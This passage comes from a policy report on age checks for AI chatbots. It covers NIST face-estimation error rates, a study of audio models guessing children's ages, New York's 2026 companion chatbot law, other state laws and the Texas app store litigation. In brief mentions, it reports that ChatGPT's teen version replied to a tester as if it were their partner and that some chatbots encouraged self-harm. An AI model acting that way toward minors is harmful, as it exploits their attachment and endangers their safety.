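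At Yoti's rates from the table, raising the threshold from 22 to 25 for the original million users would stop another 3,200 minors and send another 35,100 adults to a second check, or about 11 adults for each minor. Raising it from 28 to 31 would stop another 300 minors and send another 57,600 adults, or almost 200 for each minor. Rates this small are uncertain, but the pattern holds across the algorithms, and beyond some point raising the threshold mostly inconveniences adults.

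### Sex, skin tone and region of birth

With a threshold of 25, 30 of the 33 algorithms passed girls aged 14 to 17 as adults more often than boys. Yoti's newest algorithm passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. An algorithm that gives women higher age estimates also sends fewer of them to a second check. Consistent with this, Biometric Update reported that the Onfido algorithm, which the American company Entrust submitted in 2026, wrongly judged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men to be too young.

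NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, with six regions in Africa, Asia and Europe. It doesn't measure skin tone because Hanaoka and colleagues consider it unreliable to recover skin tone from a photograph, and they expect algorithms to respond to many other facial features, such as cheekbones and eyebrows. The regions leave out the Americas, so an African American teenager born in Ohio has no direct counterpart in these results.

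Error rates can differ widely by region of birth. At a threshold of 25, one algorithm from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology passed 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa and 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. The company's next version cut the West African rate to 10%, but it still passed 37% of the boys born in East Asia. For 23 of the 33 algorithms, the pass rate for 17-year-old boys was highest among those born in West Africa. But one of Dermalog's algorithms passed 31% of 17-year-old girls from Eastern Europe and 11% of those from East Africa.

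When face software is biased, the larger problem for chatbots is often that it overestimates minors' ages, rather than that it wrongly turns people away. A 17-year-old judged to be an adult gets the adult chatbot, and if this happens more often in some groups, the protections reach those groups less reliably. An operator can reduce the gap by choosing an algorithm whose results differ little between groups, which a single average for all users would not show. Idemia's newest algorithm passed at most 3% of the 17-year-old boys from any of the six regions.

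Newer algorithms seem to be narrowing the gaps. In February 2026 the American company ROC had the lowest average error of any developer for both men (2.5 years) and women (2.9 years) from West Africa, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. A smaller average error usually helps, but the pass rate for people like them is still what matters to teenagers.

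### Age from a voice

Young children tend to talk to chatbots instead of typing, so an operator might try to estimate their age from speech. Stewart and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI models that take in sound without first converting it to text can do this. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, and OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview and its successor, gpt-audio.

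The recordings came from two existing collections of American children's speech. One has 28 children aged 5 to 10 talking to a voice assistant. The other has classroom conversations, from which the researchers selected 250 children aged roughly 8 to 11. For every clip, they asked each model whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was, asking each question three times.

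Every child was under 13, but between 2.5% and 42.5% of answers put the child over 13, depending on the model and the type of clip. Every model that answered the questions also put some children over 18. The models' estimates rose with the children's ages, but on scripted clips Gemini's were off by an average of 1.5 years, compared with 1.1 years for guessing seven for every child.

When the researchers added background noise in various ways, Gemini answered the over-13 question wrongly only 6.1% of the time. But over 27 attempts per child, it judged 68% of the children to be over 13 at least once, so a child who can ask again has a good chance of passing.

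The models estimated age less accurately from text alone than from audio. Gemini and GPT-4o each judged more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13 from transcripts of 30-second clips, compared with 11.6% and 2.5%, respectively, from audio of the same speech. Many voice products still transcribe speech before a language model processes it, which discards the pitch and pronunciation that indicate a speaker is a child.

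Stewart and colleagues also ran into three failures that triggered no error message. In one, a faulty version of the Google client library used to send recordings to Gemini encoded each file twice, so the model received an unreadable string. Gemini still returned confident ages for most clips and described young children as having mature adult voices. Its estimates averaged 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4. After the researchers updated the library, the estimate for one 7-year-old's recording fell from 48 to 7.

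Another failure came from a change of model. OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview in May 2026 while the researchers were still collecting data. Its replacement, gpt-audio, refused all 924 attempts at each of the two yes-or-no questions, and when the researchers asked for an age, it requested the clip they had just sent. An operator that had tested its age check only on the old model would not have known how the new one behaves. If the product treats users as children after a refusal, gpt-audio makes no mistakes on this test, but if it treats them as adults, every child gets through.

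The third failure was inconsistency. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers, a model classified the speaker as over 18 but not over 13. On one set of clips, 39.5% of Nemotron's yes-or-no answers put the speaker over 13, but only 8.9% of its age estimates did. Accepting a user as an adult only when the yes-or-no answer and the estimate agreed cut the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and clip type. Even under this rule, 23.6% of children got past Nemotron at least once in repeated attempts on one set of short clips.

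This is weaker evidence than NIST's. The study included no teenagers or adults, so it can't show how many adults a voice check would restrict or how it would classify a 15-year-old. It also didn't test software built specifically to estimate age from speech. Newer models may estimate age from voices more accurately than these did, but that wouldn't repair a corrupted recording or stop a supplier from replacing a model. Those failures could also affect a face scan, and a test like NIST's wouldn't detect them, because NIST runs the algorithm itself, without the operator's app, network or suppliers.

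### From a test score to a decision

Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* that a laboratory score alone cannot justify using an age check. They reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children and divided each check into four parts: the evidence a user supplies, the software or person that evaluates it, the resulting claim about age, and the decision that follows. Researchers usually measure only one part. An accuracy test measures how well software evaluates a face, but the harm to a user depends on the decision. A wrongly refused user may be briefly delayed on one service and prevented from making a lawful purchase on another.

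They argue that a system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy at ages near the threshold, and none of the publications they reviewed shows how often a system is wrong about a 15-year-old. NIST's figures support the point about overall accuracy. Three of the 33 algorithms have the same average error on the office portraits, 3.2 years, but at a threshold of 25 they pass 6.8%, 14.8% and 16.9% of 17-year-olds. ROC's algorithm of February 2026 was among the ten most accurate for almost every group by average error, but ranked only 25th for wrongly passing people aged 17 to 22.

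The same thing happens at a much higher age limit. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) describes a system with an average error of 2.94 years that wrongly rejected 21.4% of eligible people at a threshold of 60.

NIST has largely filled the gap that Ma and colleagues describe, though. Its tables show how often each algorithm estimates a 15-year-old to be 25 or over, with rates from 0.4% to 33.6%. An operator that uses these rates instead of the headline average can learn mainly which products to rule out. An algorithm that takes half of 17-year-olds for people of 25 or over is unfit for any service that must exclude minors, however well the rest of the service works.

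A good score in NIST's test is not enough to approve a product, because the test leaves out much of what happens in use. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises, make-up or live sessions in which a person can try again, and they set no minimum accuracy because applications have different needs. Deliberate evasion could push the real share of missed minors well above the published one. According to Lueks and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines for online platforms assess whether an age check is accurate, works reliably in real conditions, resists circumvention, intrudes as little as possible and avoids discrimination. NIST's test covers only accuracy and some aspects of discrimination.

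The operator also has to decide which mistakes it can accept, which no test can settle. Ma and colleagues recommend that it start with the decision, work out how certain it needs to be, and only then choose the evidence and the software. For a chatbot that moves doubtful users to a teen version, a narrow buffer may be enough. For one that shuts minors out, a wide buffer protects more of them, but it is fair to adults only if those who fail the scan have another way to prove their age. The choice of supplier can also change with the use. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, notes that the rankings shift with the weight given to each age, the people in the photographs, the image resolution and the threshold.

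## New York's companion chatbot law and similar duties on operators

On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law that bars chatbot operators from offering under-18s twelve kinds of features, such as posing as a human or claiming to be the user's friend. The operator, not the app store or the phone maker, has to establish who is an adult. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

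State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Gonzalez worked closely on it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

### What counts as a companion

New York's companion chatbot law has been in force since November 2025 and defines AI companions fairly narrowly. *Section 1700 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025) describes an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The system must remember earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, ask emotional questions the user didn't invite, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Character.AI's personas meet all three conditions. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT doesn't fit the definition, partly because the law exempts systems designed and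 marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

The new law covers far more. Its enacted text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that people address in ordinary language, by text or voice, and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The bill's first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), called such a system an "advanced chatbot". Legislators later changed the term to "covered AI companion" but kept the definition. So the law covers ChatGPT and AI homework tutors as well as Character.AI and simulated boyfriends.

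The exemptions cover only chatbots that a business uses internally and chatbots used solely for customer service, efficiency, research or technical help. Chatbots in the second group must also be unable to respond on other topics, so a shop's parcel-tracking chatbot is not exempt if it will also discuss the customer's weekend.

### The twelve features

Under the law, an operator may not give a minor a chatbot that:

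- suggests it is human, alive or capable of human emotions, even as a fictional character
- claims a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- presents statements as its own opinions, or makes emotional appeals
- flatters the user
- asks about the user's emotions without a prompt
- uses what the user said about health or personal matters more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session
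- deceives minors about being a machine that feels nothing
- promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults
- puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
- produces sexually explicit material
- has any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation.

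Some of these rules would restrict ordinary, useful behaviour. A history chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a class of 15-year-olds would fall under the rule against suggesting that a chatbot is a human character. If a girl mentions a nut allergy on Monday, a chatbot would not be allowed to use that fact when she asks for a recipe on Tuesday.

The memory rule may also conflict with suicide prevention. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to do more for users who show repeated signs of crisis, and an operator can't recognise signs repeated over several days without using what the user said before. The attorney general could settle this by regulation.

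In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, which helped develop the law, calls it the strongest of its kind in the country.

The legislature dropped the bill's ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me" but tightened its rule on flattery. The January version barred flattery only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The enacted law bars flattery altogether, so a tutoring chatbot could break it by telling a 12-year-old she is brilliant.

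### Establishing that a user is an adult

The prohibition protects every user in New York by default, including adults. An operator may offer a user any of the twelve features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor, and doesn't actually know otherwise.

Under the law, an operator can avoid age checks entirely by giving everyone the restricted chatbot. Operators must give visitors without an account the restricted version. An operator that runs an approved check doesn't appear to be liable for minors the check misses, because the law defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18.

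Courts may have to decide whether an operator "knows" a user's age when she tells it to the chatbot. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that testers were 13, but their accounts stayed in the adult version. If a statement in a conversation gives the company actual knowledge, it would be in breach on those accounts, regardless of what its age model had concluded.

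The law takes its approved age-check methods from the rules under New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalised social media feeds for minors. According to *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, the attorney general released those rules in July 2026. They allow age estimation, age inference and age verification, but limit how often a method may mistake minors for adults. The limit is 1% for children aged 8 to 13 and rises with age to 15% for 17-year-olds. An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year, including how well it resists circumvention.

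These limits go further than the child-safety laws that Stewart and colleagues reviewed, none of which set an error rate. They would also exclude some of the face-scanning software that NIST tested, even with a threshold of 25.

ChatGPT's age prediction would also have had trouble complying if its reported 12% miss rate was right. The limit on misses is 15% even for 17-year-olds and far lower for young children, so an average of 12% across all minors could comply only if nearly all of them were close to 18. OpenAI may have improved the system since that measurement.

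The SAFE for Kids rules take effect on 25 January 2027, more than three weeks after the chatbot law. Until rules are in force, an operator must use a "reasonable" method that guards against circumvention and keeps as little information as possible. It may accept self-declaration only from users who say they are minors. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without a government document or keep the user anonymous to the operator.

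Operators must also delete the information they collect for the age check immediately after each attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it. Persona can keep ChatGPT users' selfies and documents for up to seven days, which may be too long under this rule.

### Penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The January version also let injured users sue, and presumed that a chatbot that encouraged a user's self-harm had contributed to it. Legislators removed both provisions.

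The attorney general can seek court orders, damages, repayment of profits and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The text doesn't specify whether a violation means one user, one conversation or one message. If each user counts as one violation, an operator that gave 1,000 minors a chatbot with a barred feature could owe up to $25 million in civil penalties.

A court can also order an operator to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm it trained on that data. Such an order would go further than the exception for minors in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, which does not cover the AI models.

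The law lets operators either exclude minors or build a version for them that never flatters or offers an opinion. At these prices, a small operator may find it cheaper to exclude them. Even ChatGPT's teen version, which replied to one tester as if it were their partner, would probably have broken the New York law.

### The objection on behalf of adults

The Business Council, New York's main business lobby, opposed an earlier version of the bill in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It objected that adults would have to pass an age check before using standard chatbot functions. It argued that operators would then have to collect sensitive data about everyone, creating privacy and security risks that might outweigh the protection. It also saw a contradiction in the bill, which defined a minor by the operator's actual knowledge but required the operator to check every user.

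The contradiction is less serious than the Business Council suggests, because the check is something an operator must do beforehand, while actual knowledge determines its liability for mistakes. But the check still burdens adults. An adult who wants a chatbot that remembers her illness from one day to the next, or offers a view on a film, has to let the operator establish her age, and an operator that uses age inference has to analyse her behaviour to do so.

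The sponsors' published remarks don't answer this objection directly. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse reports that Gonzalez spoke of "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children" and of companies profiting from underage customers, and that Bores called the law the strongest in the country. The enacted text partly meets the objection. The January version required only one method that didn't rely solely on a government document or that kept the user anonymous. The final law requires a choice of methods, which gives an adult without a passport or driving licence a better chance of passing.

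### Knowing a minor's age and finding it out

Twelve states had laws on companion chatbots before Hochul signed the new one. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require operators to tell users they are talking to an AI and to direct those who express suicidal thoughts to help. The laws differ on which chatbots they cover and on when an operator has to treat someone as a minor.

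In the table, "companions" means chatbots with human-like features that sustain a relationship over several conversations. The precise wording varies by state.

| Law | Chatbots covered | When protections for minors apply | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (2026) | Almost any general chatbot | Unless an approved check finds that the user is an adult | January 2027 |
| Colorado | Any that simulate human conversation | The operator must estimate users' ages | January 2027 |
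| Georgia | Companions | The operator must estimate age where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it | 2027 |
| Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Any that simulate human conversation | Generally when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor | 2027 |
| Hawaii, Oregon, Washington | Companions | Generally when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor | Hawaii already; the others in 2027 |
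| California | Companions | When the operator knows that the user is a minor; a 2026 law adds age assurance | 2025 law already |
| New York (2025), Rhode Island | Companions | No extra protections for minors | New York already; Rhode Island in 2027 |

Suppose a 14-year-old registers as 19 and then asks for help with her middle-school homework. If the law protects only users the operator knows are minors, the company can reply that it didn't know her age. A "reason to know" standard is stricter, because the homework is evidence of her age and a company that ignores it takes a legal risk. But neither standard requires the company to look for such evidence, and the less it learns about its users, the fewer duties it has. The advantage of both standards is that adults don't have to prove their age.

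A duty to estimate age removes the reward for not looking, at the cost of some restricted adults.

Connecticut adds a ban on offering a companion chatbot to minors if the operator can reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. General language models can produce a wide range of responses, so a cautious operator might exclude minors in Connecticut altogether.

### Colorado's draft rules

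Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which the legislature passed in May 2026, requires operators to estimate age using "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods. The attorney general's office published draft rules on 11 August to explain those terms, although the act doesn't require any rules, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

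The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) wouldn't let operators rely on self-declaration alone to check a user's age, or on a payment method that minors can also use. Operators also couldn't make a government document the only option. They could collect only the data needed for the check, and couldn't use it for anything else unless the law required it. They couldn't treat an inconclusive check as grounds for deciding that a user is an adult.

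The draft gives four examples of accepted methods. An operator could follow the international standard for age assurance, match an identity document to a live photo, assess the online history of a verified email address, or accept a cryptographic proof that shows a user is over 18 without revealing anything else about them.

Colorado combines the operator's own age check with checks made elsewhere. If a law provides for an age signal from an operating system, app store or device, as a separate Colorado statute does, the operator must use it. But the operator must not wilfully disregard reliable evidence that contradicts the signal. For example, the signal wouldn't excuse the operator if a parent had set up a phone with a false birth date and the user kept asking about eighth-grade algebra.

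An operator would have to revise its estimates of users' ages as new evidence arrives, including from conversations. In deciding whether the operator wilfully ignored a minor's age, the attorney general would consider whether the user had said she was a minor, often discussed high school or consistently spoke as the child in conversations about parents. The attorney general would also consider whether the sign-up form automatically filled in an adult birth date. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts closely fit these factors.

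The draft is much vaguer about accuracy. It calls for tested methods with error rates "in line with industry standard rates" but gives no figure. OpenAI has responded to the 12% miss rate by saying that its system performs to industry standards, which might be a good defence under that wording. New York's limits would require the company to show separately how many 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds it missed.

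The draft also tries to separate companions from other chatbots, because some of Colorado's exemptions depend on whether a service simulates emotional companionship. The attorney general would consider whether users can give the chatbot a name, gender, avatar or backstory, whether it offers continual validation, and whether it remembers past conversations. ChatGPT has some of these features, so marketing alone wouldn't determine whether a service counts as a companion.

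These rules may change before they take effect. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In its comments for the hearing, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of operators' duties (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and the Chamber pointed out that such a promise doesn't bind later enforcement. The privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules.

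NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, wants Colorado to interpret the age duty in a way that avoids a constitutional problem. It cites court orders against age-verification laws in Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana, and says those laws burdened adults' and minors' access to lawful speech. The laws concerned social media, not chatbots, and in 2025 an appeals court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued. The same year, the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites. By that reasoning, an age check before sexual role-play should be easier to defend than one adults must pass before a chatbot can express an opinion.

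### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a chatbot law when Hochul signed New York's. The House approved a package of bills in June 2026, and a Senate committee advanced others in August. Proposals in Congress include the GUARD Act and the SAFE KIDS Act.

The GUARD Act, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, would make chatbot operators responsible for checking ages. Every user would need an account, and the operator would have to verify each account holder's age by something better than a typed birth date. Operators would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners completed the check. Minors could not use AI companions.

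The GUARD Act, as introduced, would be stricter for adults than New York's law. In New York, an operator can let adults use a restricted chatbot without checking their age, but the GUARD Act would require adults to prove their age before using any chatbot. It would also leave less room for safer defaults, because it would bar minors from companion chatbots instead of changing how the chatbots behave. The federal App Store Accountability Act would make app stores responsible for checking ages.

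States can also use their consumer protection laws against operators. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under these laws, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

### Foreign services and models on a home computer

New York's law applies to any operator, wherever it is based, whose chatbot a person uses while physically in New York. But a small companion service with no American staff, offices or bank account can ignore a lawsuit, and the attorney general may have nothing to seize. An app store could remove its app, but its website would still work, and the law gives the attorney general no express power to make internet providers block it.

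The law can do even less about a model on the user's own computer. Several companies publish models that anyone can download, and free software lets people run them without an internet connection. The user needs no account, and no company sees the conversation, so nobody can check her age or restrict the chatbot's replies.

It isn't clear that anyone has a duty in this case. The January version of New York's bill covered developers as well as operators, but the enacted law applies to whoever "provides" the companion to a user. A company that published only model files could argue that it had provided just a component of a companion. Colorado's draft may reach further, because it counts selling or licensing a service to a third party as making it publicly available. Even if the publisher were liable, it couldn't recall the copies, and people could keep sharing them.

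Running a capable model at home takes a fairly powerful computer and some patience, so most teenagers probably don't do it. Those most attached to a companion have the strongest reason to try, like the Reddit user who built a replacement with an AI coding tool.

A more ordinary gap arises when a child uses an adult's account. An operator checks the person who opens the account, so a 14-year-old who uses her father's on the family tablet has the same access he does. Under Colorado's duty to reassess, the operator might identify her as a minor if she talks about school often enough, but it would then have to decide whether to restrict her father as well.

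## Texas's App Store Accountability Act: age checks in the app store

Texas requires the app store, rather than the chatbot's operator, to check users' ages. Its App Store Accountability Act covers almost every app, so a store has to treat a companion chatbot the same way as a dictionary or a newspaper. The legislature passed it in May 2025, by 30 to 1 in the Senate and 120 to 9 in the House. Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, blocked it days before it was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Since 28 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, has let the state enforce it while two lawsuits continue.

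### From a new account to a download

The Texas Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act* requires app stores to verify a person's age category when someone in Texas opens an account. The categories are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 and over. Stores must use a "commercially reasonable" method. The Georgetown scholar Meg Leta Jones (2025) gives identity documents, credit cards and biometric scans as examples in *App Stores, Device Makers Thrust Into Age Verification Battle*. Unlike New York's rules, the Act sets no maximum error rate. A store that applies widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith isn't liable for its mistakes.

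If the user is a minor, the store must link the account to a parent's or guardian's account and verify that this person is an adult with legal authority over the child. Legal authority is harder to verify than age, because a driving licence shows its holder's date of birth but doesn't list their children.

The store must then get the parent's consent for every app the minor wants to download or buy, and for every purchase inside an app. Parents can't approve several at once. With each request, the store must show them the app's age rating, the content that led to that rating, the personal data the app would collect and how the developer protects it. Only certain emergency, crisis hotline and college-testing apps are exempt.

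Developers rate their own apps, using the same four categories. The store must let them see each user's age category and whether a parent has consented, and they must build a system that checks both. They may use this information only to apply age restrictions, comply with the law, and set safety features and defaults, and they must delete it after completing the check. Deletion is awkward for developers who offer a teen version of a chatbot, because they have to keep a record that a user is a teenager or ask the store again.

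A developer must also tell the store before making a significant change, and the store must then ask parents for consent again. Significant changes include collecting new types of data, adding advertisements or new things to buy, altering the age rating, and materially changing what the app does or how it feels to use. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit interpreted a material change as one that could influence a parent's decision to let a minor keep using the app.

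Chatbot operators often replace the model behind their product. Under that reading, an update that made a companion more affectionate would probably count as material, and one that added protections for teenagers might too. *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (Western District of Texas, 2025) records Google's warning that the rule could deter developers from making safety updates, because each might require new consent for millions of minors.

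The attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per violation. Parents can also sue stores and developers for damages, according to Jones.

### Apple's and Google's systems

Apple applies the Texas rules to accounts created in the state since 4 June 2026. Adults can confirm their age with a credit card or a scan of a government document, as Thurrott's *Apple Now Makes Age Verification Mandatory for Using the App Store* (2026) explains. Under-18s must join a Family Sharing group, which links the accounts of a household. Apple also switches on Ask to Buy for them, which requires a parent to approve each download or purchase, whatever the app's rating. Parents can't turn it off, even for a 17-year-old.

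Apps can ask Apple for a user's age category through the Declared Age Range API. The response also indicates how the user's age was verified, according to iClarified. An operator could then rely more on an age backed by a document than on one backed by weaker evidence. In Texas, users with new accounts can't refuse to share their age range, so a horoscope app can learn it as easily as a chatbot can.

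Google's equivalent is the Play Age Signals API. According to Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*, an app can call it while running and receive one of four age ranges (0–12, 13–15, 16–17 or 18+), or ranges the developer has chosen. It returns signals for Texas accounts created after 28 May 2026. Developers can report a significant change without publishing a new version of the app, and Google sends them a report when a parent withdraws approval. Google doesn't require developers to use these tools, but the Texas law requires them to get the information and act on it.

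A companion app such as Chai, where users talk to AI characters, could request the user's age range each time it opens and block open-ended chat for everyone under 18. It could also give the three age groups under 18 different settings. The Act leaves that choice to the developer, as long as the developer checks the user's age category and the parent's consent.

Some developers have had trouble with Apple's interface. In July 2026 a contributor to the forum thread *DeclaredAgeRange API not triggering in regulated regions (Brazil, Utah)* (2026) reported that the interface treated a tester in Texas, with a Texas account, as outside the scheme. The tester may have been using an account created before June, so this may not be a general fault.

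Older accounts are the largest gap in the law's coverage. The Act requires a check when someone "creates an account", and both companies apply it only to new ones. A 13-year-old who opened an account in 2025 could therefore reach 18 without a store ever checking her age or asking her parents about a chatbot. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group suing to block the law, describes it more broadly, saying that anyone in Texas has to prove their age before downloading apps (CCIA, 2026).

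### A companion app on a 15-year-old's phone

A 15-year-old in Texas who opens an app store account needs her mother's consent to download a companion app. If her mother refuses, the girl never reaches the chatbot's sign-up form, where she could enter a false birth date, and the operator doesn't need to estimate her age from her conversations.

If her mother agrees, the operator learns that the user is 13 to 15 and has permission, but the Act doesn't require the chatbot to behave any differently. In Texas her mother can approve a chatbot that claims to be her friend, while New York would bar the operator from giving her one even with her mother's permission.

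A parent deciding about a companion app can't tell from its rating how it will respond after three months of conversation. A developer can rate a film or a game by looking at its content, but a chatbot writes new replies for each user. The Act also doesn't specify what content suits each age category, so developers have to rely on existing industry standards, which they may apply to chatbots in different ways.

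The age signal may matter more to the operator than the parent's consent. An operator that receives "13–15" can't easily claim it thought the user was an adult, a defence that laws based on actual knowledge leave open. For a user under 13, the signal probably also gives the operator the knowledge that triggers the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. But Texas had not passed a companion chatbot law by October 2026, so the signal doesn't give the girl the protections she would have in Oregon or Washington.

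The parental check also makes it harder for teenagers to get help in private. They need a parent's approval to download a commercial mental health chatbot or a meditation app. The exemption for crisis hotlines covers only apps that work without an account, collect little data, and are backed by a government body, nonprofit organisation or authorised emergency service. A teenager whose parents refuse to respond to requests can't download any other apps.

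### Chatbots that bypass the store

A child whose parent refuses consent for a companion app can still open the same chatbot's website in the phone's browser. According to the federal court for the Western District of Texas, the Act doesn't apply to preinstalled apps such as Safari. That exception would also cover a preinstalled AI assistant.

A parent who approves a messaging app also approves any chatbot already in it. If the developer adds one later, that is probably a material change, so the store should ask for consent again, provided the developer reports it. The developer could use the age signal to switch off only the chatbot for minors, although the Act doesn't require this.

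If a 14-year-old opens a chatbot that her father installed on a shared tablet, the operator receives a signal that the user is an adult. The Act protects a developer that relies on the store's information in good faith. Under Colorado's draft rules, the operator would still be expected to act on her repeated remarks about school. A Texas court might decide that ignoring such remarks wasn't good faith, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly.

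The law covers only stores that distribute apps to mobile devices, so it mostly excludes computers, including the school laptops on which many children use AI. Its definition of an app store is broad enough to include websites that offer Android apps for direct download, but Texas would find it hard to enforce the law against an anonymous site overseas.

### The injunction and the stay

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Apple, Google and Amazon, sued Texas in October 2025, as did the advocacy group Students Engaged in Advancing Texas. Both argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

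On 23 December 2025 Pitman issued preliminary injunctions, which stop the state from enforcing a law until the court can hear the full case. Texas appealed, and on 28 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit suspended the injunctions in an unexplained two-paragraph order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026). Goldman, a law professor who opposes all laws that require online age checks, objected in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* (2026) that an order without reasons is virtually impossible to appeal.

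The same judges replaced it on 4 June with an order that gave reasons. Two of the three concluded that Texas was likely to win its appeal, while Judge Catharina Haynes agreed only with the sentence granting the stay. CCIA then asked the Supreme Court to restore the injunction. On 6 July Justice Samuel Alito turned down both groups in one-sentence orders, as ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reported. He gave no view in them on whether the law is constitutional.

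The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal itself on 4 August. The judges seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman, according to *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (Swift, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December. The appeal concerns only whether Texas can enforce the law during the case, so even if Texas won, the case would still need a final ruling.

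### A bookstore or a shopping mall

The outcome may depend on how strictly the courts examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, Texas has to prove that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law has to advance an important goal without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

Pitman applied strict scrutiny and compared the Act to a law requiring bookstores to check every customer's age at the door. He found that the Act treated apps differently according to their content, because a minor can download a college-testing app without consent but needs consent for a newspaper's app. Texas had also acknowledged that it wanted to shield minors from speech it considered harmful. He thought the law restricted far too much, since it covered even weather apps, and far too little, since minors could find the same material through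 Safari.

The Fifth Circuit judges reasoned that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. A child who downloads an app accepts terms about that data and sometimes gives up the right to sue. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, likewise argued that the law lets parents "review the commercial transactions" offered to their children, according to MediaPost's *Texas Urges Court To Uphold Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026). Courts apply a less strict test to limits on commercial speech, and under that test Texas doesn't have to close every gap at once. The browser gap therefore weakens the law's protection of children much more than it weakens the state's legal defence.

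An obvious difficulty with the commercial argument is that buying a book is a commercial transaction too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Pitman relied on *Brown*, but the Fifth Circuit's order doesn't mention it. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported CCIA, warns in its *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026) that classifying app stores as purely commercial threatens a great deal of protected speech.

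Texas has a stronger argument about the scope of the injunctions, which stopped it from enforcing the law against anyone. In 2025 the Supreme Court restricted such orders, and the Fifth Circuit judges thought any relief should cover only the student plaintiffs and identified CCIA members. Narrower relief might change little in practice, because CCIA's members run the main app stores. The judges also doubted that the challengers could justify blocking the whole law, which would require showing that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

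Evidence about chatbots has played only a small part in the case. A brief that Jones co-wrote in support of the law described suicides after conversations with chatbots, and another supporting brief, which the Fifth Circuit cited, described chatbots that encouraged self-harm. Pitman noted that Texas itself had never given these harms as its reason for the law. He held that the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny because the state hadn't supplied evidence connecting its goals to its methods.

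Texas conceded that a law aimed at apps with proven addictive qualities would be less restrictive. An app store check for companion apps alone would be closer to such a law, if the state could show that those apps are addictive. But opponents could object that it singled out one kind of speech.

### What the pornography ruling supports

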